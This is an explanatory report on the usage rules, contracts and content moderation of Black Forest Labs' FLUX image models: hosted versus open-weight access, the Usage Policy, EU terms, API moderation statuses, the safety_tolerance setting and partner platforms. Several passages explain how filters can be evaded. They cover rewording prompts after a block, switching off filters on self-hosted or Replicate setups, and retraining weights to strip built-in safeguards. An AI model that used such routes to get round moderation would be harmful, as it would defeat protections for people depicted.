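# Usage rules and content moderation for Black Forest Labs' FLUX image models

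## Black Forest Labs and the three ways to use FLUX

FLUX is a family of AI models that generate and edit images from written instructions, or prompts. Its developer is Black Forest Labs (BFL), a company with offices in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco. VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion creators launch Black Forest Labs* reported that Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann led the company at its launch. The founders had earlier created Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. BFL announced its launch on 1 August 2024, with $31 million in seed funding and its first models, FLUX.1 (Black Forest Labs, 2024).

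BFL has grown quickly. According to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), by October 2026 it had a team of 100 and had raised more than $450 million, and it named Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the firms building on its models. Customers of Envato, a platform for creative work, had generated more than 51 million images with FLUX, and many of them will never have dealt with BFL directly.

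Black Forest Labs (BFL) keeps some models on its own servers and charges for each image. It publishes the weights of others, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can run or alter them on their own hardware. BFL calls this mixture "open core" in *FLUX.2* (2025), its launch post for the second generation. The mixture matters a great deal for usage rules because BFL can check every request that reaches its servers, but not those made to a copy running on someone else's hardware.

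### Hosted models and open weights

The split goes back to the first release in August 2024, when BFL kept FLUX.1 [pro] on servers and published the weights of two related models, [dev] for non-commercial use and [schnell] under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. In October it launched the FLUX API, a paid interface for software. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, called the tiers "a potentially workable business model", and BFL has kept them since. The dates below come from BFL's launch posts and *Release Notes* (2026).

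| Model | Release | Access | Licence for published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | 1 August 2024 | Hosted only | None |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 1 August 2024 | Open weights | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 1 August 2024 | Open weights | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [pro] and [flex] | 25 November 2025 | Hosted only | None |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 25 November 2025 | Open weights | Non-commercial, with a paid commercial licence on offer |
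| FLUX.2 [max] | 16 December 2025 | Hosted only | None |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 15 January 2026 | Hosted and open weights | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 15 January 2026 | Hosted and open weights | FLUX Non-Commercial License |
| FLUX 3 Image | 1 October 2026 | Hosted only | None |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Hosted and open weights | FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | 3 December 2026 | Hosted only | None |

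Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced the third generation on 23 July 2026 as a single model trained on images, video and audio. Video came out first, and image generation reached the API only in October. Two weeks later BFL published a smaller version with 5.6 billion parameters, which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) presents as small enough for consumer graphics cards. The newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, is available through the API and a browser tool called Image Studio. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) also invites companies to license FLUX weights privately and run customised models on their own infrastructure, so "hosted only" describes what the public can get, and a large customer may get more.

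Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) records that BFL released neither training code nor training data for FLUX.2 [dev], and that its licence is not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. The 4B version of [klein], licensed under Apache 2.0, has far fewer restrictions.

### One prompt, three routes

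Take a harmless prompt: "a red bicycle leaning against a bakery window".

Suppose a developer has built a greeting-card app on the FLUX API from Black Forest Labs (BFL). In BFL's contracts, the developer is the party who builds the application and agrees terms with BFL, and the end user is the customer who types the prompt. The app sends the prompt to BFL, and the model runs on servers operated by BFL or its contractor. Automatic checks, known as moderation, can block the request at two points. If they flag the prompt on arrival, the app receives the status "Request Moderated" and no image. If they flag the finished image, the app receives the status "Content Moderated" and BFL withholds the image. Since 15 June 2026, BFL has also returned the category that triggered the block, such as "Violence".

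The developer can also refuse a prompt, and has some duty to do so. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) require developers to have "reasonable content screening mechanisms" of their own. Both companies can therefore see the bicycle prompt. BFL also takes a perpetual licence to use inputs and outputs, including to train its models.

A person can also use FLUX without going through a developer, by typing a prompt into BFL's playground, a web page for trying the models. Black Forest Labs' *Website and FLUX Terms of Service* (2026) covers this use. BFL uses software and human reviewers to find violations there, and it accepts appeals from users who think it removed an image or restricted their access by mistake. Playground users can write to the company to opt out of having their data used for training, but the API terms have no matching clause.

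On a partner platform, another company offers FLUX to its own customers. For example, Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, announced in Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) that customers could run that model on its computing platform. The bicycle prompt then goes to Cloudflare's machines, so Cloudflare can see and refuse it. Running open weights doesn't require sending the prompt to BFL. Other partners add rules or filters. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) binds customers of Invoke's hosted image service to a separate set of FLUX terms, under a licence that Invoke holds from BFL. NVIDIA pairs the 4B [klein] model with its own filter, the Cosmos guardrail.

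When a partner sells a model whose weights Black Forest Labs (BFL) has not published, it is less clear whose servers run the model. BFL offered FLUX.2 [pro] and [flex] through "launch partners" without describing the arrangement. A partner might forward each prompt to BFL or run a private copy, and customers have to ask which. An ordinary API customer may not act as a partner platform, because the API terms forbid developers from hosting an endpoint that third parties use to build FLUX into their own products.

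The last route is self-hosting. Someone downloads FLUX 3 Image Klein from Hugging Face, a site for sharing model files, and loads it in ComfyUI, a program for running image models. Black Forest Labs says the INT8 build, which stores the weights at reduced precision, can run with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and generate an image in under nine seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a card found in gaming computers. The user's own computer generates the bicycle image, so no other company can see the prompt. Only a filter the user chose to run, or a limit inside the model itself, could interfere with the request.

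A user who runs FLUX on rented hardware depends on the rental company and its terms. A business that self-hosts FLUX for its own customers sees their prompts and decides what to refuse, as BFL does in the greeting-card example. BFL may still learn how much such a business generates. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), the paid licence for [dev] models, requires licensees to report usage data such as the number of images.

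### Three kinds of restriction

A contractual prohibition is a promise not to do something. An inference filter is software, separate from the image model, that checks inputs or outputs during image generation. A trained-in safeguard is a limit that the developer builds into the model's weights by filtering the training data or by further training, so every copy of those weights includes it. People often use a phrase like "FLUX doesn't allow that" for all three, but they fail in quite different ways.

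Someone who ignores a contractual prohibition can still generate the image, and faces consequences only if BFL finds out. Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* (2025) allows the company to suspend or close a developer's account without notice. The developer must also cut off any end user who breaks the rules, and cover BFL's costs if a third party sues. If someone has downloaded the weights under the paid licence, BFL can end the licence and demand that they delete the weights, but it cannot delete them itself.

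When a user sends a forbidden prompt to the FLUX API, the filter acts immediately, and the user gets a moderation status instead of an image. They can reword the prompt and try again, and they will get the image if the filter misses the new wording. Deliberately evading the filter also breaches the Developer Terms. A filter is much weaker on a self-hosted system because whoever controls the computer can switch it off.

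A safeguard trained into the model may produce no visible refusal. BFL filters training data and applies targeted safety training, according to Move the Needle. Someone who asks for the unwanted content will typically get a picture that leaves it out or renders it badly, or the content itself if the training didn't work. If the model runs on a private machine, nobody else learns of the attempt. The safeguard remains in the downloaded weights, but a person who has them can try to remove it by retraining the model.

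The three do not cover the same ground, even on BFL's own servers. A playground user who passes off the bicycle picture as a photograph of a real event breaks the website terms, and no filter could have caught this, because the breach happens after the image exists. Receiving an image therefore does not prove that its use is permitted. A prompt may also be blocked without breaking a rule, since "violence" is a moderation category, but Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), the company's list of forbidden uses, has no general ban on violent pictures of adults.

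*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 survey from Stanford, distinguishes between acceptable use policies, API policies and model cards. An acceptable use policy restricts what people do with a model, by content or by purpose. An API policy covers conduct on the interface, such as sending too many requests or building a forbidden service on it. Developers publish a model card alongside a model to describe its intended uses and limits, and the card is generally not an enforceable contract. A line about unsuitable uses in a FLUX model card therefore carries less weight than the same line in the Usage Policy.

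Klyman groups safety training and output filters under "model behavior policy". That works for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but with FLUX the two need separate names, because safety training comes with the weights while a filter is a separate program that the user may never install. Klyman also doubts how far use restrictions bind anyone who holds open weights, since enforcement is largely untested and few people are paid to do it. But Klyman thinks a clear policy still deters some misuse, because most users are not bad actors.

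### The documents and where each applies

Three abbreviations recur in BFL's documents and in discussion of them. CSAM is child sexual abuse material. NCII, or non-consensual intimate imagery, means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. C2PA metadata is a signed record of how a file was made, attached to the file under an industry standard. BFL also calls such records "Content Credentials" in its contracts.

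The main contracts fit inside one another. Every developer accepts the Developer Terms, and then the service terms for whichever product they use.

| Document | What it governs | Last revised | EU version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer Terms of Service | The general contract with developers | 26 June 2025 | 26 August 2026 |
| FLUX API Service Terms | Use of models on BFL's servers | 4 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
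| Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms | Paid use of downloaded [dev] models in an application | 26 June 2025 | 26 August 2026 |
| Usage Policy | Forbidden uses, on every route that BFL's terms cover | 4 August 2026 | Same text, with an added list for EU users |

If the service terms conflict with the Developer Terms, the service terms take precedence for that service only. The API Service Terms also take precedence over the Usage Policy. The playground has its own contract, the website terms of 1 August 2026, which also incorporate the Usage Policy. The table leaves out the licences that come with freely downloadable weights, such as Apache 2.0 and the FLUX Kommunity License, which apply to people who self-host without buying the commercial licence.

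The EU versions apply to developers who are in the European Union or who use FLUX through an establishment there. Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026), these developers contract with BFL GmbH in Freiburg under German law; developers elsewhere contract with Black Forest Labs Inc. under Delaware law. EU developers get more protection against losing access. BFL must act proportionately and normally give them notice and a chance to fix the problem before it suspends an account.

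Some other differences between the terms may come more from their dates than from the regions they cover. The EU terms forbid developers to upload images of anyone under 18 or to remove Content Credentials. The June 2025 terms for the rest of the world contain neither rule, but they are fourteen months older, and the August 2026 Usage Policy already bans removing credentials everywhere.

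## What the Usage Policy forbids and whom it binds

The Usage Policy, which Black Forest Labs last revised on 4 August 2026, contains fourteen prohibitions for all users and additional ones for users in the European Union. Anyone who accepts it promises not to use FLUX in a forbidden way or "allow others" to do so. The promise about others affects developers most, because they are responsible for what their customers type.

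Some prohibitions depend on consent and some on whether the act is illegal. A few depend on purpose alone, so even an innocent picture can break them. The table omits two rules against breaking into computer systems and reverse engineering them.

| Wrong | What BFL forbids | What decides a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse of real people | Realistic sexual, intimate, degrading, defamatory or misleading depictions | Lack of consent |
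| Abuse of real people | Impersonation and exposure of personal information | Unlawfulness or violation of privacy rights |
| Abuse of real people | Harassment, threats, stalking and bullying | The conduct itself |
| Unlawful content | Any unlawful content, including CSAM and NCII | Unlawfulness |
| Harm to minors | Sexual, violent, obscene or otherwise harmful depictions | The content itself |
| Deception | False pictures of events, things or people | Likely deception without disclosure |
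| Elections | Content that misleads voters | Intent or likely deception |
| Elections | Political campaigning and electoral advertising | Purpose alone, on the broader reading |
| Tampering with provenance | Removing or altering C2PA metadata and watermarks | The act itself |
| Military, surveillance and biometric use | Any such use, and any law enforcement use | Purpose alone |
| Automated decisions | Decisions that no human takes part in | Harm to legal rights, or a binding obligation |
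| Discrimination | Discrimination in jobs, housing, finance or education | Unlawfulness |
| Infringement | Content that violates someone else's rights | The violation, whatever the user knew |

### Real people and minors

The policy forbids realistic, abusive pictures of a real person unless that person has given "verified, documented, and informed consent". Spoken consent alone is therefore not enough, although BFL doesn't explain who should verify consent or how. The rule covers only realistic depictions, so it doesn't apply to cartoons.

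BFL lists non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an example of unlawful content, so it is unclear whether that ban applies where making such an image is legal. The consent rule still covers most of these cases, because it forbids realistic sexual pictures of people who haven't agreed to them, whatever the local law.

The policy's restrictions on depicting minors apply to drawings as well as photographic images, even if the image is lawful and a parent has given permission. The word "violent" may cover more than BFL intended. A textbook illustration of children fleeing a bombed city arguably depicts minors in a violent manner, and the policy has no exception for education or news.

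The policy does not forbid sexual images of imaginary adults where they are lawful, but Black Forest Labs could still object to them. Both versions of its Developer Terms also forbid using FLUX in an "insensitive" or "otherwise objectionable" manner, which is broad enough to cover almost anything.

### Deception and provenance

Two rules on deception overlap. One forbids pictures that falsely represent something and would probably deceive a reasonable viewer, unless the user makes "appropriate or lawful disclosures". The other forbids creating or using output in a fraudulent or misleading way, and doesn't mention disclosure. A clear label should usually satisfy both. For example, an estate agent who adds furniture to a photograph of an empty flat probably complies only if a caption discloses the change.

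The provenance rule forbids removing C2PA metadata, watermarks and similar signals, and making or distributing tools that remove them. It applies regardless of intent, so a developer whose app loses the metadata when it shrinks image files may be in breach. The playground terms forbid only intentional removal and allow exceptions where the law permits them.

### Forbidden purposes, decisions and infringement

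BFL forbids "any military, surveillance or law enforcement purpose". An army recruiting poster would seem to break this rule whatever the image showed. The same clause forbids biometric processing, inferring sensitive information about people, and use in a "high risk AI system" as the law defines it. In the EU, that category includes systems that screen job applicants.

Users may not use FLUX to make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, or that create or change a binding obligation, even a favourable one. An insurer would break this rule if it used FLUX to settle claims from photographs with no human involved. The rule may matter more as FLUX takes on what BFL calls "Tasks", which include research and using tools on a user's behalf.

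Whether content breaks the discrimination rule depends on other laws. For example, a landlord who generated adverts to deter tenants of one ethnicity would break the rule wherever such advertising is illegal. The infringement rule is harsher on honest users, because someone who unknowingly receives a close copy of a protected character has still generated infringing content. BFL warns that outputs may resemble existing work and leaves users to check.

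### The extra list for the European Union

Users in the EU may not turn FLUX into a high-risk system or use it for any practice that the EU AI Act prohibits. BFL gives nine examples, including social scoring, predicting crimes from people's characteristics, and assessing emotions at work or school. Most have little to do with making pictures, but the one about sexual imagery bears directly on FLUX.

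The wording of BFL's ban closely follows an amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, or that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". BFL uses the same adjectives in the same order. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, eleven days before BFL revised its policy, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two prohibitions took effect on 2 December, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. BFL's EU users had therefore accepted the ban by contract about four months before it applied as law.

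BFL left out some of the Act's limits. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the law only if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards against it. A person or business using the system breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of producing such material. BFL forbids integrating FLUX into any system that "generates or manipulates" such material, so a developer whose app's filter failed once might breach BFL's wording without breaking the law. The developer could reply that BFL presents the clause as an example of what the Act prohibits, so the Act's limits should apply to the clause too.

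The introductory part of the regulation lists safeguards a company might use, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. An EU developer who relied on a usage policy alone would be taking a considerable risk. The same text excludes cartoonish depictions, and nude art that does not realistically show an identifiable person.

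EU users also face two standards of consent. A person who signs a general release may have given the documented, informed consent that BFL requires everywhere, but the EU standard requires them to agree explicitly to the particular generation or manipulation.

The policy shows only its latest revision date and has no list of changes, so it is hard to tell what else changed in August. The EU clause on intimate imagery, at least, seems recent, because it closely matches the July regulation. BFL had an earlier acceptable use policy for FLUX.1 [dev]. AmenoSW complained in *Oversight Issue*, a post on that model's Hugging Face page, that users had to accept the policy before they could open it.

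### Three hard cases

Suppose a satirist wants a picture of a government minister asleep on a heap of banknotes, captioned "AI-generated satire". The caption should satisfy the rule on deceiving viewers, but the rule on real people has no exception for satire or labelled images. If the picture is realistic and "degrading", the satirist needs the minister's documented consent, which the minister is unlikely to give. A cartoon avoids that rule. BFL doesn't define "degrading", so it is unclear whether ordinary mockery qualifies.

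The contracts can be stricter than the policy here. Playground users promise that they have the consent of any identifiable person they ask FLUX to depict. In its EU Developer Terms, Black Forest Labs requires "informed, documented consent" whenever an input contains a person's name or likeness. Read literally, this means that typing the minister's name requires consent, even for a cartoon. The June 2025 terms for other developers require consent for uploaded images of people but not for a typed name, so they restrict the satirist least.

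The policy leaves unclear whether a candidate may make a truthful poster of herself for her own campaign. One sentence forbids "disinformation or content" meant or likely to mislead voters, and then adds the purposes of political campaigning, electoral advertising and "voter suppression". On a narrow reading, the whole sentence covers only dishonest material, as the words "disinformation" and "voter suppression" suggest. On a broad reading, it forbids any campaign material, true or false.

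The broad reading fits the grammar better, and the playground terms support it. Those terms, which BFL revised three days earlier, forbid use "for political campaigning or lobbying purposes" without mentioning deception, so the candidate clearly can't make her poster in the playground. The Usage Policy's wording leaves some doubt about a developer's app, so the developer would be wise to get BFL's written permission before selling posters to campaigns.

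The third case is a parent who wants to remove red-eye from a photograph of a six-year-old. The Usage Policy allows this, since nothing about the picture is harmful. The EU Developer Terms forbid it, because developers may not upload images, videos or personal data "relating to individuals under the age of 18", or let their end users do so. Elsewhere in the terms, BFL accepts consent from a person's "lawful representative", which would normally include a parent, but the ban on uploads has no exception for such consent.

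This is a serious problem for the greeting-card app if its developer is in the EU, because family photographs are an obvious choice for a card. Even "Happy 6th birthday, Mia" might count as personal data about a child, depending on whether typing a prompt is "uploading". An adult's own childhood photograph is probably acceptable because the person is no longer under 18, though BFL doesn't address it. The playground terms contain no matching ban, so a parent could edit a child's photograph on BFL's own website, subject to the general rule on consent, while an EU developer's app would have to refuse it.

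### How the duties pass down

The minister and the child are not parties to any of these contracts, and BFL's Developer Terms give outsiders no rights. If a developer ignores the consent rules, BFL can act on the breach, but the person in the picture has to rely on the law.

End users of an app generally have no direct contract with Black Forest Labs (BFL) for that use. Instead, BFL's API terms for developers outside the EU require developers to bind their end users to terms "at least as restrictive as the FLUX Usage Policy". BFL's *EU API Service Terms* (2026) contains the same requirement. BFL can update the policy on reasonable notice, and developers may then have to revise their own terms to match.

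BFL requires developers to do "reasonable" screening but doesn't specify a method, error rate or list of categories, so a small developer cannot easily tell whether a simple word filter would be enough. Developers must immediately cut off any end user who breaks the rules or whom BFL reasonably suspects of breaking them. The Developer Terms don't require any warning or hearing for the end user.

BFL accepts much less responsibility itself. It reserves the right to screen inputs and outputs, remove them, and pass information to law enforcement, but says it has "no obligation" to screen and that doing so "may be impossible". As far as these contracts go, BFL runs the filters on its servers by choice, so developers can't treat them as a promised service.

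Black Forest Labs' general Developer Terms outside the EU appear to have stayed the same since 26 June 2025. That version was still current in June 2026, though the company may have replaced it since. The previous version, dated 29 May 2025, already included the duty to bind end users and the statement that the company need not screen. The June 2025 version added the paid licence for self-hosting.

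A partner platform can impose similar duties on its own customers. Microsoft sells access to FLUX through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, under terms that BFL can enforce as a third party. Microsoft's customers must bind their end users to terms that protect BFL at least as much as the Usage Policy does. The customers must also monitor for abuse, and either filter content or review outputs before distributing them. This is more flexible than BFL's own API terms, which always require screening of inputs.

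### Who pays, and who can lose access

The developer promises to cover BFL's costs, known as an indemnity, when a third party sues over the developer's app, its inputs or the use of its outputs, and when an end user brings any claim against BFL. The indemnity applies even if no one has broken a rule.

Suppose a customer of the greeting-card app makes a degrading picture of a former partner, and the former partner sues BFL. The developer must pay for BFL's defence even if BFL's filter let the picture through. The developer may run the defence and negotiate any settlement if it acts in time.

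The developer will also struggle to hold BFL liable for filtering errors. In both versions of the terms, developers release BFL from claims over "content filtering, and content moderation, or the failure to implement adequate content filtering". This covers a filter that blocks too much as well as one that blocks too little. For example, if BFL wrongly rejected every Christmas card in December, the developer would have given up its claim for the lost sales.

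Under another section of the EU version, nothing in the terms restricts liability for intentional harm, gross negligence, or injury to life, body or health caused by negligence. The release should therefore not protect BFL if its moderation failed through gross negligence. For ordinary negligence, BFL is liable only if it breaches a central obligation of the contract, and the terms cap damages at the fees the developer paid in the previous six months. Outside the EU, the cap is the greater of six months' fees or $100, and the release also covers claims the developer doesn't yet know about.

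The two versions differ more over suspension. Outside the EU, BFL only needs to believe that a developer has broken the terms. In the EU, it needs a material breach or another listed ground, such as security or a legal duty. BFL must limit the suspension to the users, services or content that caused it, and restore access once the reason has gone. It can skip the usual advance notice when the breach is severe enough to make a warning unreasonable.

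BFL also promises EU developers that it will consider freedom of expression and of the media when it enforces the rules. That might lead BFL to remove one picture and leave the app running, though it doesn't give the satirist permission to depict the minister. These protections may be weaker when a developer exceeds the limits on API requests. In that case, the EU API terms let BFL suspend or permanently block access. They contain no notice requirement, and they override the Developer Terms where the two conflict. A developer who disputes a suspension under the EU terms must go to arbitration in Zurich, which could easily cost a small company more than its FLUX account is worth.

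## How hosted FLUX is filtered, by Black Forest Labs and by partner platforms

BFL doesn't promise any particular standard of filtering in its contracts, so developers have to work out what the filters do from the technical documentation and their own tests. BFL clearly explains the order of its checks and who pays for a blocked image, but says much less about what the checks let through.

### One request from start to finish

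Black Forest Labs' *Image Generation with Text Prompts* describes the FLUX API as asynchronous: a developer's software first asks for an image, then asks separately for the result. Suppose the greeting-card developer branches out into film posters, and a customer wants one for a horror film. The app sends this to the address for FLUX.2 [pro]:

```
{
  "prompt": "Horror film poster, an axe in a cabin door",
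  "safety_tolerance": 2
}
```

BFL replies with a task ID, a polling URL where the app can check for the result, and a cost in credits. The example below uses real fields with invented values.

```
{
  "id": "task-123",
  "polling_url": "https://...",
  "cost": 3
}
```

BFL checks the prompt and any input images first, and a "Request Moderated" status means that the model never ran. Say this prompt passes, but the finished poster has a good deal more blood on it than the customer asked for. When the app next checks the polling URL, it gets this:

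```
{
  "id": "task-123",
  "status": "Content Moderated",
  "result": null
}
```

If the poster had passed, the status would have been "Ready" and the result would have included a link to the image. Black Forest Labs (BFL) now also returns the category that triggered a block, but the sample replies in its error documentation don't include it.

The second check is necessary because a picture can contain things that nobody typed. FLUX.2 [pro] expands prompts by default before generating an image. FLUX 3 Image searches the web by default, according to CodeReport Global's programming guide *FLUX 3 Image API* (2026). In editing, the prompt may reveal almost nothing. Users of FLUX 3.1 Image can brush over an outfit in a photograph and describe a replacement. This is useful to a clothes shop, but someone could also use it to try to undress a stranger, so the filter has to examine the pictures as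 well as the prompt.

BFL charges for neither kind of block, so it bears the computing cost of any image it makes and then withholds. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, a help page last updated on 12 June 2026, says that only requests ending in "Ready" use credits. Black Forest Labs' *Why did my request fail?*, updated the same day, lists both moderation statuses as "Not charged". The cost in BFL's first reply is therefore provisional, and the current version of Black Forest Labs' *Get Result* includes a field for the settled cost.

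Developers can easily mishandle a moderation block because it arrives as a task status rather than an HTTP error code, which web software normally checks for. An app that keeps checking until it sees "Ready" will never stop after a block. CodeReport Global's sample program avoids this by continuing only while the status is "Pending", "Reasoning" or "Generating", and by stopping after 120 checks at 1.5-second intervals. "Task not found" is unrelated to moderation and means that the task ID is wrong or has expired.

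After a block, BFL suggests describing the desired image more specifically, checking that input images comply with the Usage Policy, or raising the tolerance setting. CodeReport Global advises against resending the same request unchanged. That is sound advice after "Request Moderated", since the same words will probably fail the same check. After "Content Moderated", retrying might work because the model can generate a different image from the same prompt.

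BFL's advice to rephrase is slightly at odds with its contractual ban on evading the filter. Changing "shoot the bride" to "photograph the bride" clarifies an innocent request, while replacing a banned word with a code word evades the filter, but the API receives a rewritten prompt in both cases. A developer who thinks BFL has blocked something wrongly can email its support team with the request ID.

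### What safety_tolerance changes

The safety_tolerance parameter sets how strict both checks are. The strictest setting is 0, and the default is 2. The developer's software sends the value with each request, so end users can change it only if the developer lets them.

BFL's own pages disagree about the top of the scale. The error documentation gives a range of 0 to 6, while the June 2026 help page gives 0 to 5. The pages for individual models explain most of the conflict, because the range depends on the model:

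- FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], an older editing model, accepts 0 to 6, according to Black Forest Labs' *Edit or create an image with FLUX.1 Kontext [pro]*.
- FLUX.2 [pro] accepts 0 to 5, according to Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [pro]*.
- The hosted version of FLUX.2 [klein] 9B also accepts 0 to 5, according to Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [klein] 9B*.

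The error documentation therefore matches FLUX.1, while the help page matches FLUX.2. If a developer moves an app from Kontext to FLUX.2 [pro] and leaves the value at 6, BFL will probably reject the request as invalid.

Input images don't appear to lower the maximum, since BFL lists a single range for each model whether or not the request includes an image. Kontext accepts up to four input images, and FLUX.2 [pro] accepts up to eight.

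The safety_tolerance range is unconfirmed for FLUX 3 Image and FLUX 3.1 Image. The help page says the parameter is available on "all generation endpoints", but BFL wrote that almost four months before it released FLUX 3 Image. CodeReport Global's guide to FLUX 3 Image covers prompts, aspect ratios, reference images, web lookup and layout, but doesn't mention safety_tolerance. It warns that the API rejects any field it doesn't recognise. The omission doesn't prove that BFL has removed the setting, but developers should check the current list of fields before sending it to either model.

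BFL describes the top value only as "least strict", so developers can't assume it turns filtering off. For FLUX.2 [pro], BFL invites developers who want a value above 5 to contact its team, but it doesn't say on that page who qualifies or what they would have to show.

BFL also doesn't publish what each level permits. A developer can't look up whether level 4 allows a bloodied axe, whether a higher level relaxes every category equally, or whether some checks stay the same at every level. It would be surprising if the checks for child abuse material changed between levels. BFL doesn't publish how often the hosted filters block harmless pictures or miss forbidden ones, either. Its published safety tests with the testing firm Cinder cover models with downloadable weights, not the hosted filters.

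The best substitute is a private test in which the poster developer runs a few hundred typical prompts at levels 2 and 4 and compares which are blocked. The developer would pay only for successful requests. The results would apply only to that developer's kind of prompt, and BFL could change the filter soon afterward.

The Usage Policy and the developer's contractual duty to screen apply in full at every tolerance level. A developer who chooses level 5 because the default blocks too many legitimate posters may therefore well need a stronger filter of their own.

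### What the filters look for

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe*, a February 2026 post on preventing misuse, lists four types of content that the company filters on its hosted services: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and representations of self-harm. The word "including" introduces the list, so there may be others. The four types overlap only partly with the Usage Policy.

| Request | Under the Usage Policy | Named filter category |
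| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic sexual picture of a real person without consent | Forbidden | Sexual content |
| Gory poster for a horror film | No general ban | Violence and gore |
| Lawful nude of an imaginary adult | No general ban | Sexual content |
| Charity leaflet that depicts self-harm | No general ban | Self-harm |
| Truthful poster for an election candidate | Forbidden on the broader reading | None |
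| Army recruiting poster | Forbidden | None |
| Realistic picture of an invented flood, posted as news | Forbidden | None |

The mismatch arises because software can estimate how much blood or bare skin a picture shows, but many of BFL's rules depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether someone agreed to appear in it or where the user plans to post it. Two users could submit identical requests for a nude portrait of the same adult, one with that person's signed release and the other with a grudge and no consent. A filter that treats the requests the same way will either block the user who has consent or allow the one who doesn't.

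Passing BFL's moderation, even at the strictest setting, therefore does not show that an image complies with the usage rules. To comply with rules about an image's purpose, the developer has to ask customers what the image is for or decline certain kinds of work.

BFL says it has a "reporting relationship" with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from online companies. The post doesn't specify what leads BFL to make a report or how many it has made. BFL also monitors its hosted services for patterns of misuse and may ban users or developers, so someone who repeatedly requests forbidden material may be banned even if the filter blocks every attempt.

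BFL adds C2PA metadata to images from its hosted services. The metadata doesn't block any images, but it might help someone who sees a fake image of a flood on a social network recognize it as AI-generated, if the network reads and displays the metadata.

The record can also be lost after a picture is downloaded. CodeReport Global notes that download links for FLUX 3 Image expire after an hour, so an app has to save its own copy of any picture it keeps. Resizing that copy can strip the metadata that holds the record, and a screenshot doesn't include it. So although a valid record is good evidence that a picture came from an AI model, a missing one is very weak evidence that it didn't.

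### How partner platforms handle filtering

Whose filter applies depends largely on whether the partner forwards requests to BFL or runs the model itself. Cloudflare does both. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* lists that model as "Proxied", meaning Cloudflare forwards requests. Cloudflare's *flux-2-klein-9b* lists the smaller model as "Cloudflare-hosted", so customers can't assume that BFL filters their prompts.

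Vercel, which hosts web applications, lets customers adjust BFL's tolerance setting when they use FLUX1.1 [pro]. Runware sells access to many AI models, and its documentation, *Black Forest Labs*, describes the same control for the models that BFL hosts. Replicate, which also sells access to models, has its own safety checker, described in *Safety checking*. Microsoft's *FLUX.2-pro* describes a model that Microsoft hosts and manages. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* describes the Cosmos guardrail, which has one part that works before generation and another that works after it.

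| Platform and model | Who appears to run the filter | Setting for customers | Can customers switch it off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare, FLUX.2 [flex] | BFL | 0 to 5, default 2 | No off switch listed |
| Vercel, FLUX1.1 [pro] | BFL | 0 to 6, default 2 | No off switch listed |
| Runware, models that BFL hosts | BFL | 0 to 6, default 2 | No off switch listed |
| Replicate, FLUX base model and its fine-tuned versions | Replicate | Safety checker on or off | Yes, through the API |
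| Microsoft, FLUX.2 [pro] | Not stated | None listed | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | NVIDIA, or whoever runs the download | None listed | Not stated |

Replicate is the clear exception. It keeps the checker on for people who generate images through its website, but lets developers disable it when they call the model from their own software. It allows this because the checker sometimes flags safe pictures and some developers would rather use a different filter. This is reasonable for a film studio with its own reviewers, but risky for a small app whose developer turns the checker off to stop complaints and doesn't replace it. Replicate's page is undated and doesn't mention FLUX.2, so developers should confirm that the option still exists for the model they want.

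Runware's documentation gives the filter setting a range of 0 to 6 for every model that BFL hosts, including FLUX.2 [pro], for which BFL's own maximum is 5. Runware may have negotiated a higher limit, or it may have copied the range from FLUX.1. A customer who sends 6 could get looser filtering or an error. Runware doesn't list the setting for FLUX.2 [dev] and [klein], which have published weights. According to its page for FLUX.2 [pro], Runware also has a separate content check that customers configure with another parameter. One request can therefore be subject to both BFL's filter and Runware's check, and relaxing one leaves the other in place.

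Microsoft's page gives the least information about filtering. It lists FLUX.2 [pro] as "Hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud service, which suggests that Microsoft runs a copy and doesn't forward prompts to BFL. The lack of any mention of a filter doesn't establish whether one exists. Microsoft's terms require customers to filter content or review outputs either way, so they need to find out whether there is a filter before they launch.

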